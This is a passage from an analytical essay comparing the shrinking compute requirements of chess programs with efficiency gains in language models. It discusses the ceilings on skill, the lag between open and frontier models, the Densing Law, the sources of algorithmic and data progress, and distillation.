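Mathematics and programming are the obvious candidates. Written mathematics is a few thousand years old and programming less than a century old, so evolution can't have refined our ability at either. Moravec grouped theorem proving with chess, and had an early example. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer, slower than the one on which Stockfish 8 would match Kasparov.

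This is a serious objection to dismissing the game record because the human bar was low. Much of what gives people economic or military power, such as engineering, finance, codebreaking and finding software flaws, is also recent and depends heavily on formal reasoning. If the human bar is low in those fields too, a small machine might pass it while housework still needs a large one. The proofs of 2026 fit this view, although we can't tell from them how much computing power the skill needs.

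But a skill can be recent and still draw on old abilities. *Ripples and Puddles* says that people's deep sense of shapes and symmetries guides geometric proofs, and that creative work depends more on such processes than on explicit procedure. A mathematician choosing which problem to work on probably uses far more of the brain than a clerk adding up a column. Similarly, a programmer has to work out what a customer wants, which is partly a social skill.

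It is also hard to tell in advance where the human bar is low. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* points out that Deep Blue won narrowly, by two games to one with three draws. In 1997 anyone could reasonably have concluded that people were good at chess, since beating them had taken a special machine. People learned how little computation the task needed only after the software improved. The human bar in programming may look just as low in twenty years, but the newness of the skill is weak evidence for that on its own.

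### The ceiling in chess

Chess also has an upper limit on skill. Every position has a fixed result if both sides play perfectly, and the best a program can do is never make a move that worsens that result for its own side. Chess has too many possible positions for anyone to have worked out the result from the starting position, but most experts expect a draw.

If so, there is also a limit to how far a perfect player could lead a very good one. A player who wins 10% of games and draws the rest scores 55%, which corresponds to a lead of

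400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45) ≈ 35 points.

The top programs draw most of their games with one another. In tests that Schröder published in January 2026 (*Diary STC rating list*), Stockfish played 3,000 games against its closest rival, Reckless, winning 670, losing 256 and drawing 2,074 (69%). In a small hobbyist tournament a month later, SCCT (2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 3,803 and Stockfish 17 at 3,800, with a margin of 5 points either way. Both versions drew about 73% of their games. Stockfish's developers had measured a gain of up to 46 points between the two versions. The choice of openings probably explains much of the gap between these results, since a slightly weaker program can more easily hold a draw from an even position.

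A high draw rate doesn't prove that programs play almost perfectly, because two programs with the same blind spot will also draw. It doesn't show how much they can still improve either. In 2016, Stockfish 7 drew 60% of the 310 games listed in a forum thread, *CCRL draw percentage?*, and Stockfish has gained hundreds of rating points since.

Once better play rarely changes the result, though, a better program is useful mainly because it needs less computation. The Stockfish developers advertised version 17 partly by saying that someone upgrading from version 14 could analyse games at least six times faster at about the same quality. They still work on playing strength, but a user with a phone can take the improvement as speed or battery life and lose almost nothing. The computing power needed for chess shrank so completely partly because using more would have gained little.

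### Does general ability have a ceiling?

Some of the tasks that make up general ability have a ceiling, such as completing a tax return, which can't be better than fully correct. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy on a standard test in the early 2000s. They also describe practical ceilings, beyond which improvement is possible but benefits nobody. For example, teaching rarer words to a device that only has to recognise a fixed set of spoken commands wouldn't make it more useful.

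Other tasks have no known ceiling. A solved problem in science usually leads to harder ones. Success in trading, litigation or war depends on being better than the opponent, so any level of skill can become inadequate when the opponent improves. Chess tournaments are competitive in the same way, but perfect play limits how far the competition can go, and there is no known equivalent for a company's strategy or a country's weapons research.

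General ability therefore probably has no single ceiling. Small models may become as good as they need to be at more and more everyday tasks, such as transcribing speech, while the largest systems continue to do better at the most demanding work.

### One efficiency gain, two budgets

Pilz and colleagues define efficiency as the performance a developer gets for each dollar spent on training compute. Cheaper chips and better algorithms both raise efficiency, and they distinguish two effects of this. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys higher performance, including for the developers who spend the most.

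A simple model shows both at once. Scores on many tests of language models rise roughly with the logarithm of size, as Barak notes, so let

level = log₁₀(efficiency × budget in dollars),

and suppose that efficiency starts at 1 and improves a thousandfold.

| | Level with $1 million | Level with $1 billion | Cost of level 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 6 | 9 | $1 billion |
| After the gain | 9 | 12 | $1 million |

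The smaller developer can now build what only the larger one could before, but the larger one has moved on to level 12 and is still three levels ahead.

If level 10 were a ceiling, with nothing above it possible or useful, the larger developer would stop there, and the gap would shrink from three levels to one. Another tenfold gain would close it. This is roughly what has happened in chess.

Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant and that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, but they note that the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods secret. If the larger budget in the example also grew tenfold, the gap would widen to four levels. But when a developer publishes a trained model's parameters, everyone else can reach that level without doing the training themselves. The analysis also concerns training, whereas a phone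 is limited by the compute and memory needed to run a model. The same reasoning applies to running a model if larger machines can use the same improvements.

### What "it will fit on a phone" means

The forecast that "it will fit on a phone" can therefore be true of a fixed level of ability but false of the frontier, the best performance that any system reaches at a given date. A phone may one day run a model as capable as the best of 2026 while data centres run much better ones. People who make the forecast usually mean a fixed level, and people who object to it often have the frontier in mind.

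For a danger threshold, the fixed level matters. If a certain level of skill in biology is enough to help somebody make a dangerous pathogen, it stays dangerous even when better models exist. The access effect then determines how many people can reach that level, and when. Since the largest developers usually reach a new capability first, they can detect the danger, and governments can prepare, before others reach it, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Some dangerous abilities may never have needed a large machine. Pilz and colleagues point out that the protein-structure program AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year, and that similar tools could help somebody develop a biological weapon.

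The frontier matters for relative power. If a contest rewards being ahead, a company or army with last year's best model on every phone is still at a disadvantage against one with this year's best model in a data centre. The side with more computing power can also run many more copies, which helps it even where both sides' models have reached a performance ceiling.

If a stronger model can find and repair software flaws before a weaker one exploits them, progress at the frontier raises the capability an attacker needs to be dangerous. This defence may not work in biology, because even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

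## How computing costs have fallen outside games

If board-game programs shrank only because of the properties of board games, the computing power needed in other fields should have fallen much less. Image recognition is an early test, because networks learn to name the objects in photographs from examples that people have labelled, without a simulator or self-play. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won the field's best-known contest by a wide margin. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less training compute by 2019 (cited in Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

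That is a gain of about 72% a year. The total gain is close to KataGo's fifty-fold advantage over ELF OpenGo in training, and chess software took 20 years to cut the compute needed to run at a fixed level of play by as much. So the compute needed for a fixed ability can fall sharply without a simulator. But image recognition, like game playing, is one narrow skill, and a machine can score every attempt. Language models are a better test of whether general ability comes to need less compute.

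### Frontier scores on a gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming card with the best models of any size. It assumed that users round each parameter to about 4 bits. On Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory and cost under $2,500, a model with 40 billion parameters takes up about 22 gigabytes. The model's working memory for a text of 8,000 tokens takes up another 7 gigabytes, and supporting software takes up 2. For the older RTX 4090, the limit was 28 billion parameters.

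For each of four measures, Epoch AI fitted one line to the best small models' scores over time and another to frontier models' scores. The lag is the average distance between the lines.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of benchmarks, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
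| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. In Epoch's data, for example, Microsoft's Phi 3 Medium, with 14 billion parameters, scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in April 2024, slightly above the 31% of GPT-4 from ten months earlier. But it rated 74 points below GPT-4 on LM Arena, which means users would prefer its answer only about 40% of the time.

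Google's Gemma 2 passed GPT-4 on both measures. It came out in June 2024, a year after that version of GPT-4, and has 27 billion parameters. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion, 67 times as many, although OpenAI has never published the number. Better cards can explain little of this drop in size, since the newer card in the study holds only 1.4 times as many parameters as the older one.

Two of the method's assumptions favour small models. A reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens before it answers, which takes about 16 gigabytes of working memory instead of the assumed 7 and leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters on the newer card. The scores also come from leaderboards and developers, who may have tested models at full precision. Rounding to 4 bits can reduce a model's ability, and in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments it removed most of the facts stored per parameter.

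### Has the lag changed since?

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its work on the subject up to October 2026, has no newer figure for gaming cards. The scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, allow a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion parameters, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3, which came out ten months earlier, scored 147.3, and the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap widely. One pair of models can't establish a trend, but a lag of ten months or slightly more is consistent with the 2025 result.

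Laptop results also show rapid shrinking. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, a user's post on Hugging Face, reports that the best Artificial Analysis index score for a model running on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months. The post calls this more than two doublings, but nobody has shown that a model scoring 40 is twice as capable as one scoring 20. Its memory figures are easier to interpret. GLM-4.6, from September 2025, scored 33 and took about 110 gigabytes, even with its weights heavily rounded. Gemma 4, a 2026 model, scored 31 and took 14 gigabytes in the version tested.

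A separate analysis, *How far behind are open models*, gives some idea of how much benchmark tuning matters. It uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private. For each score threshold, usually set at intervals of five percentage points, it counts the months between the first closed model to pass it and the first open one. For example, o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them 4.3 months later. By 2026 the gap was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

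These models can be any size, and many are far too big to run on a gaming card. If the same correction applied to small models, the lags of six or seven months in Epoch AI's study would be closer to a year, which is about what LM Arena's users found. The correction may be too large, because testers sometimes run open models through outside services that make them perform slightly worse. But for everyday work it may be too small, since developers train on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks even when they haven't seen the questions.

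Whether the gap between open and closed models is narrowing depends on the measure. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the best closed model's lead on LM Arena grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. But in Epoch AI's 2025 data, models that run on gaming graphics cards were gaining 125 points a year on LM Arena, while frontier models gained 80. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* cautions against relying on one set of benchmarks for long, because developers improve on each benchmark until it no longer distinguishes between models. Overall, open models trail closed ones by roughly several months to a year, and there is little evidence that the lag is heading towards zero.

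### The Densing Law

Lag depends on how fast the frontier moves as well as on how fast models shrink. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured shrinking more directly by asking how many parameters a model needs for a fixed score. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters, all by the same recipe. From these they fitted a formula for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the correct answers to test questions: loss = *aN*^(−*α*) + *bD*^(−*β*), where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.
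2. The reference models were too weak to do better than guessing on most of the tests. So Xiao and colleagues used stronger open models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a test score.
3. For any other model, they worked backwards from its score to find how many parameters the reference recipe would need to match it after training on a trillion tokens. This is the model's effective size.
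4. They divided effective size by actual size to get the model's density.

A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3. Xiao and colleagues applied this measure to 29 open models on five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density achieved doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched or beat the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model released four months earlier. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, reports a later estimate of 3.5 months, based on models released up to April 2025.

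The trend can't continue for long at a fixed level of ability. If the number of parameters halved every 3.5 months, a model with a trillion parameters would shrink to a million in less than six years. At 2 bits per parameter, that model could store about 250 kilobytes, less than the text of a short novel. Li also found no clear sign of the trend for obscure facts.

Xiao and colleagues say that the measured rate also depends on the benchmarks and the reference recipe. Their reference models are much smaller than most of the models they evaluate, so the formula has to hold far outside the range in which they fitted it. If developers tune small models for the five benchmarks, those models will also look denser than they are in ordinary use.

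### Cheaper to run, dearer to train

A denser model isn't necessarily cheaper to train. Training an ordinary transformer takes about six operations for each parameter and token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

If a developer halves a model's parameters and trains it on four times as much text, the model takes half as much compute per token to run but twice as much to train. The Densing Law compares every model with a reference trained on a trillion tokens, so a model trained on 15 trillion will score as denser even if its developer's methods are no better.

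Developers have been making this trade, the same kind that Jones measured in Hex, on a large scale. Epoch AI found that the number of training tokens per parameter in open-weight models has grown by a factor of 3.1 each year since 2022. Recent models are trained on 20 times as much text per parameter as would give the best result for their training compute.

The price of running models has also fallen quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks. Xiao and colleagues report that the price of running models at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 267-fold in just under two years. Halving the number of parameters every 3.3 months over that period would explain a fall of about 125-fold. The rest probably came from better chips, more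 efficient software and competition between sellers.

Two things make price an unreliable guide to whether a model will fit on a small device. A mixture-of-experts model can be cheap to run in a data centre and still need hundreds of gigabytes of memory. And a user pays for an answer rather than for a token:

cost of an answer = price per token × tokens per answer.

If one reasoning model costs a tenth as much per token as another but produces ten times as many tokens, the total cost is the same. In its 2025 study of gaming cards, Epoch AI noted that the average length of reasoning models' outputs was growing fivefold each year.

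### How much cheaper has training become?

Researchers usually measure progress in training by how much compute a better method saves. If an old method needs compute *C* to reach some level of performance and a new one needs *C*/*f*, the efficiency gain is *f*. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated *f* from published data on hundreds of language models. They concluded that training to a fixed level of performance took 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012, not counting improvements in chips.

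The estimate is fragile because almost nobody has trained an old design with a modern amount of compute, so the result of doing so has to be inferred statistically. The original study's model also assumed that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Some companies have better methods than others, and if they also tend to have more compute, the analysis can attribute the effect of compute to methods, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true yearly rate could be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, who led the original study and wrote Epoch AI's 2026 review of the evidence, accepts that this could be a devastating objection.

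Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components had saved little compute. The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from moving a step that keeps the network's signals at a steady size. A newer rule for adjusting the parameters reduced compute by a factor of 1.67, and a better way of representing word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44.

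The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results implies that a modern transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, the leading design before transformers arrived in 2017. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the two directly, the transformer needed only 7.9 times less. They suggest that an old part does worse in a modern network than in its original one, so replacing parts one by one exaggerates what each contributed. Multiplying the 7.9 by other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs (2 times), better data (3 times) and better ways of dividing text into tokens (1.6 times) gives a total saving of 76 times, far below 22,000.

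### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gain in changes that matter more as training gets larger. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million, adjusting the learning rate for each size. The final runs took three days on eight graphics processors. They then fitted

loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

to the best results at each amount of training compute *C*, where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid.

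The exponent *α* was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, whereas a transformer can use all the earlier tokens directly. Because the transformer's loss falls faster, each tenfold increase in its compute multiplies its efficiency gain over the LSTM by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. A transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern one, so those improvements save a similar proportion of compute at any scale.

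Another scale-dependent change is in how developers divide training compute between a larger network and more text. An influential rule from 2020 was to put most of any extra compute into a larger network. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that network size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, a result known as Chinchilla, after their model. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this change from published formulas instead of training new models.

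They then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the training of a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Balancing network size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 times | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Ho's estimate is still 6.5 times larger than the reconstructed total. Better data, missing innovations or errors in the extrapolation could explain the gap.

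The extrapolation assumes that the curve stays straight for another five orders of magnitude, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP. Making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, while holding the measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives a total gain of between 485 and 35,860 times. An earlier version of the paper, which Epoch AI's review discusses, gave more than 20,000 times at 10^23 FLOP. The finding that two changes account for most of the gain is more secure than the total, because it held throughout these tests.

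People who train small models have gained much less from better algorithms than the leading companies have, which matters for anyone who hopes to train general AI on modest hardware. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress improved efficiency perhaps 20 times at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would give from better chips. The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. A series of ever larger modern transformers appears to improve in efficiency by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, even if nobody invents anything, but doesn't improve at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

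### Epoch AI's review and the case for data

In Epoch AI's review of all this evidence, Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of ten each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Unlike the studies of early training alone, this estimate includes later stages such as reinforcement learning. Ho bases it on several methods whose results differ widely but mostly indicate rapid progress.

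Comparisons between individual models can give implausible rates of efficiency gain. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that implies a fivefold gain per month, or 244-million-fold per year. A comparison over a longer period seems more reasonable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, did far better than GPT-3 on the exam benchmark MMLU with about the same training compute, which suggests a twofold to fivefold gain per year.

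Ho doubts that algorithms alone could produce a gain of ten times a year. That rate would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a broadly similar design. He thinks much of the difference came from better training data, an argument he credits to Beren Millidge. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Millidge objects to using "algorithmic progress" for every improvement that compute doesn't explain. Companies have moved from raw web pages to filtered text, and increasingly to text that other models wrote for a particular purpose.

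Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, measured the effects of newer training text and newer training recipes separately. The researchers took a public recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOP of training compute, newer text improved efficiency 12.0 times and newer recipes improved it 3.7 times. Changing both together improved it 15 times over the six years, or about 1.57 times a year, which is much less than the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains would give.

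Better text may matter less for large models, which can learn from nearly everything, than for small ones, which have little capacity to waste on junk. The researchers also point out that new recipes may have helped mainly by making larger training runs possible without breaking down. Most of the text collections were different selections from the same crawl of the web, so progress from better text, unlike progress from self-play, will eventually run out unless developers can make good new text.

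### Distillation

Distillation is the most direct way to improve a small model's data. For a reasoning model it works like this:

1. A developer trains a large model, called the teacher.
2. The teacher answers a large set of questions and writes out its reasoning.
3. Where a machine can check the answers, the developer discards the wrong ones.
4. The developer trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the teacher's text, adjusting its parameters to increase Σ log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote.

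A developer with full access to the teacher can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. Each example then provides more information, because it shows which alternatives were nearly as probable.

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 gives results for both distillation and direct training on the same network, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained the direct version with reinforcement learning on checkable problems for more than 10,000 steps. It trained the distilled version on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, without reinforcement learning.

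| Test | Trained directly | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation did better on all four tests, with the largest margin on the contest problems. The teacher's text exposes the student to solutions it might never have found through practice.

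But direct training may simply need more effort. Two months later, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that it had trained mainly by reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's data, it scored 48 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 41 for the distilled model, although it was slightly behind on GPQA Diamond. This shows that the gap DeepSeek measured was not a fixed limit on what a small network can learn through reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that a small model can learn without help from larger ones, because QwQ-32B's earlier training may have included text from them.

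Distillation also makes training look cheaper than it is. Epoch AI's review describes DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. A developer starting from nothing would have needed 103%, because the teacher had to exist first. If the teacher takes training compute *T*, each student takes *t* and there are *k* students, the real cost per student is

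*T*/*k* + *t*.

With many students, the teacher's share becomes small. Published estimates of training compute usually count only *t*, so some of the measured efficiency gain comes from leaving out compute that somebody else used. As the review points out, distillation also doesn't let the developers with the most compute surpass their best teacher's abilities.

Distillation does not always produce an unusually good small model. Xiao and colleagues compared several models with existing versions compressed by distillation or by pruning (removing parts of the network), and found that the compressed versions usually had a lower density, or capability per parameter, than the originals. A distilled model can still be the best one that fits on a given device, even if it uses its parameters less efficiently than the larger model it was distilled from.

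If distillation remains the best method, small models will tend to follow large ones. This would help explain a lag of several months to a year, because a developer needs a strong teacher model before it can train a strong student. It also suggests the lag would stay short only while someone keeps building larger models and others can obtain their outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how far distillation can make up for a shortage of compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

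### Compared with the game record

The shrinking of language models resembles that of board-game programs in several ways. A score that once required a data centre can now be reached on a gaming card, mainly because of better software. Heavy training reduced the computing power needed to run the finished model, and a large model often supplied the training data, as Leela did for Stockfish. Chess also has a parallel to the scale-dependent software gains in language models. Hippke measured faster software progress among strong modern chess programs than at the level of a 1995 champion.

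Home computers took about nine years to match Deep Blue's level of play, while language models that run on a gaming card usually match frontier benchmark scores within about a year. But this comparison favors language models, because Deep Blue had already reached the level people cared about. The frontier models whose scores were matched were still well short of human experts at much of the experts' work, and even the newest models fell well short in Epoch AI's test on its own staff's tasks.

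The savings in chess came largely from searching fewer positions, while those in language models have come from training small models more, on cleaner text and on examples from larger models. These methods can teach a small model to reason much better, but they don't increase the number of facts it can store, a limit that hardly matters for a chess program.
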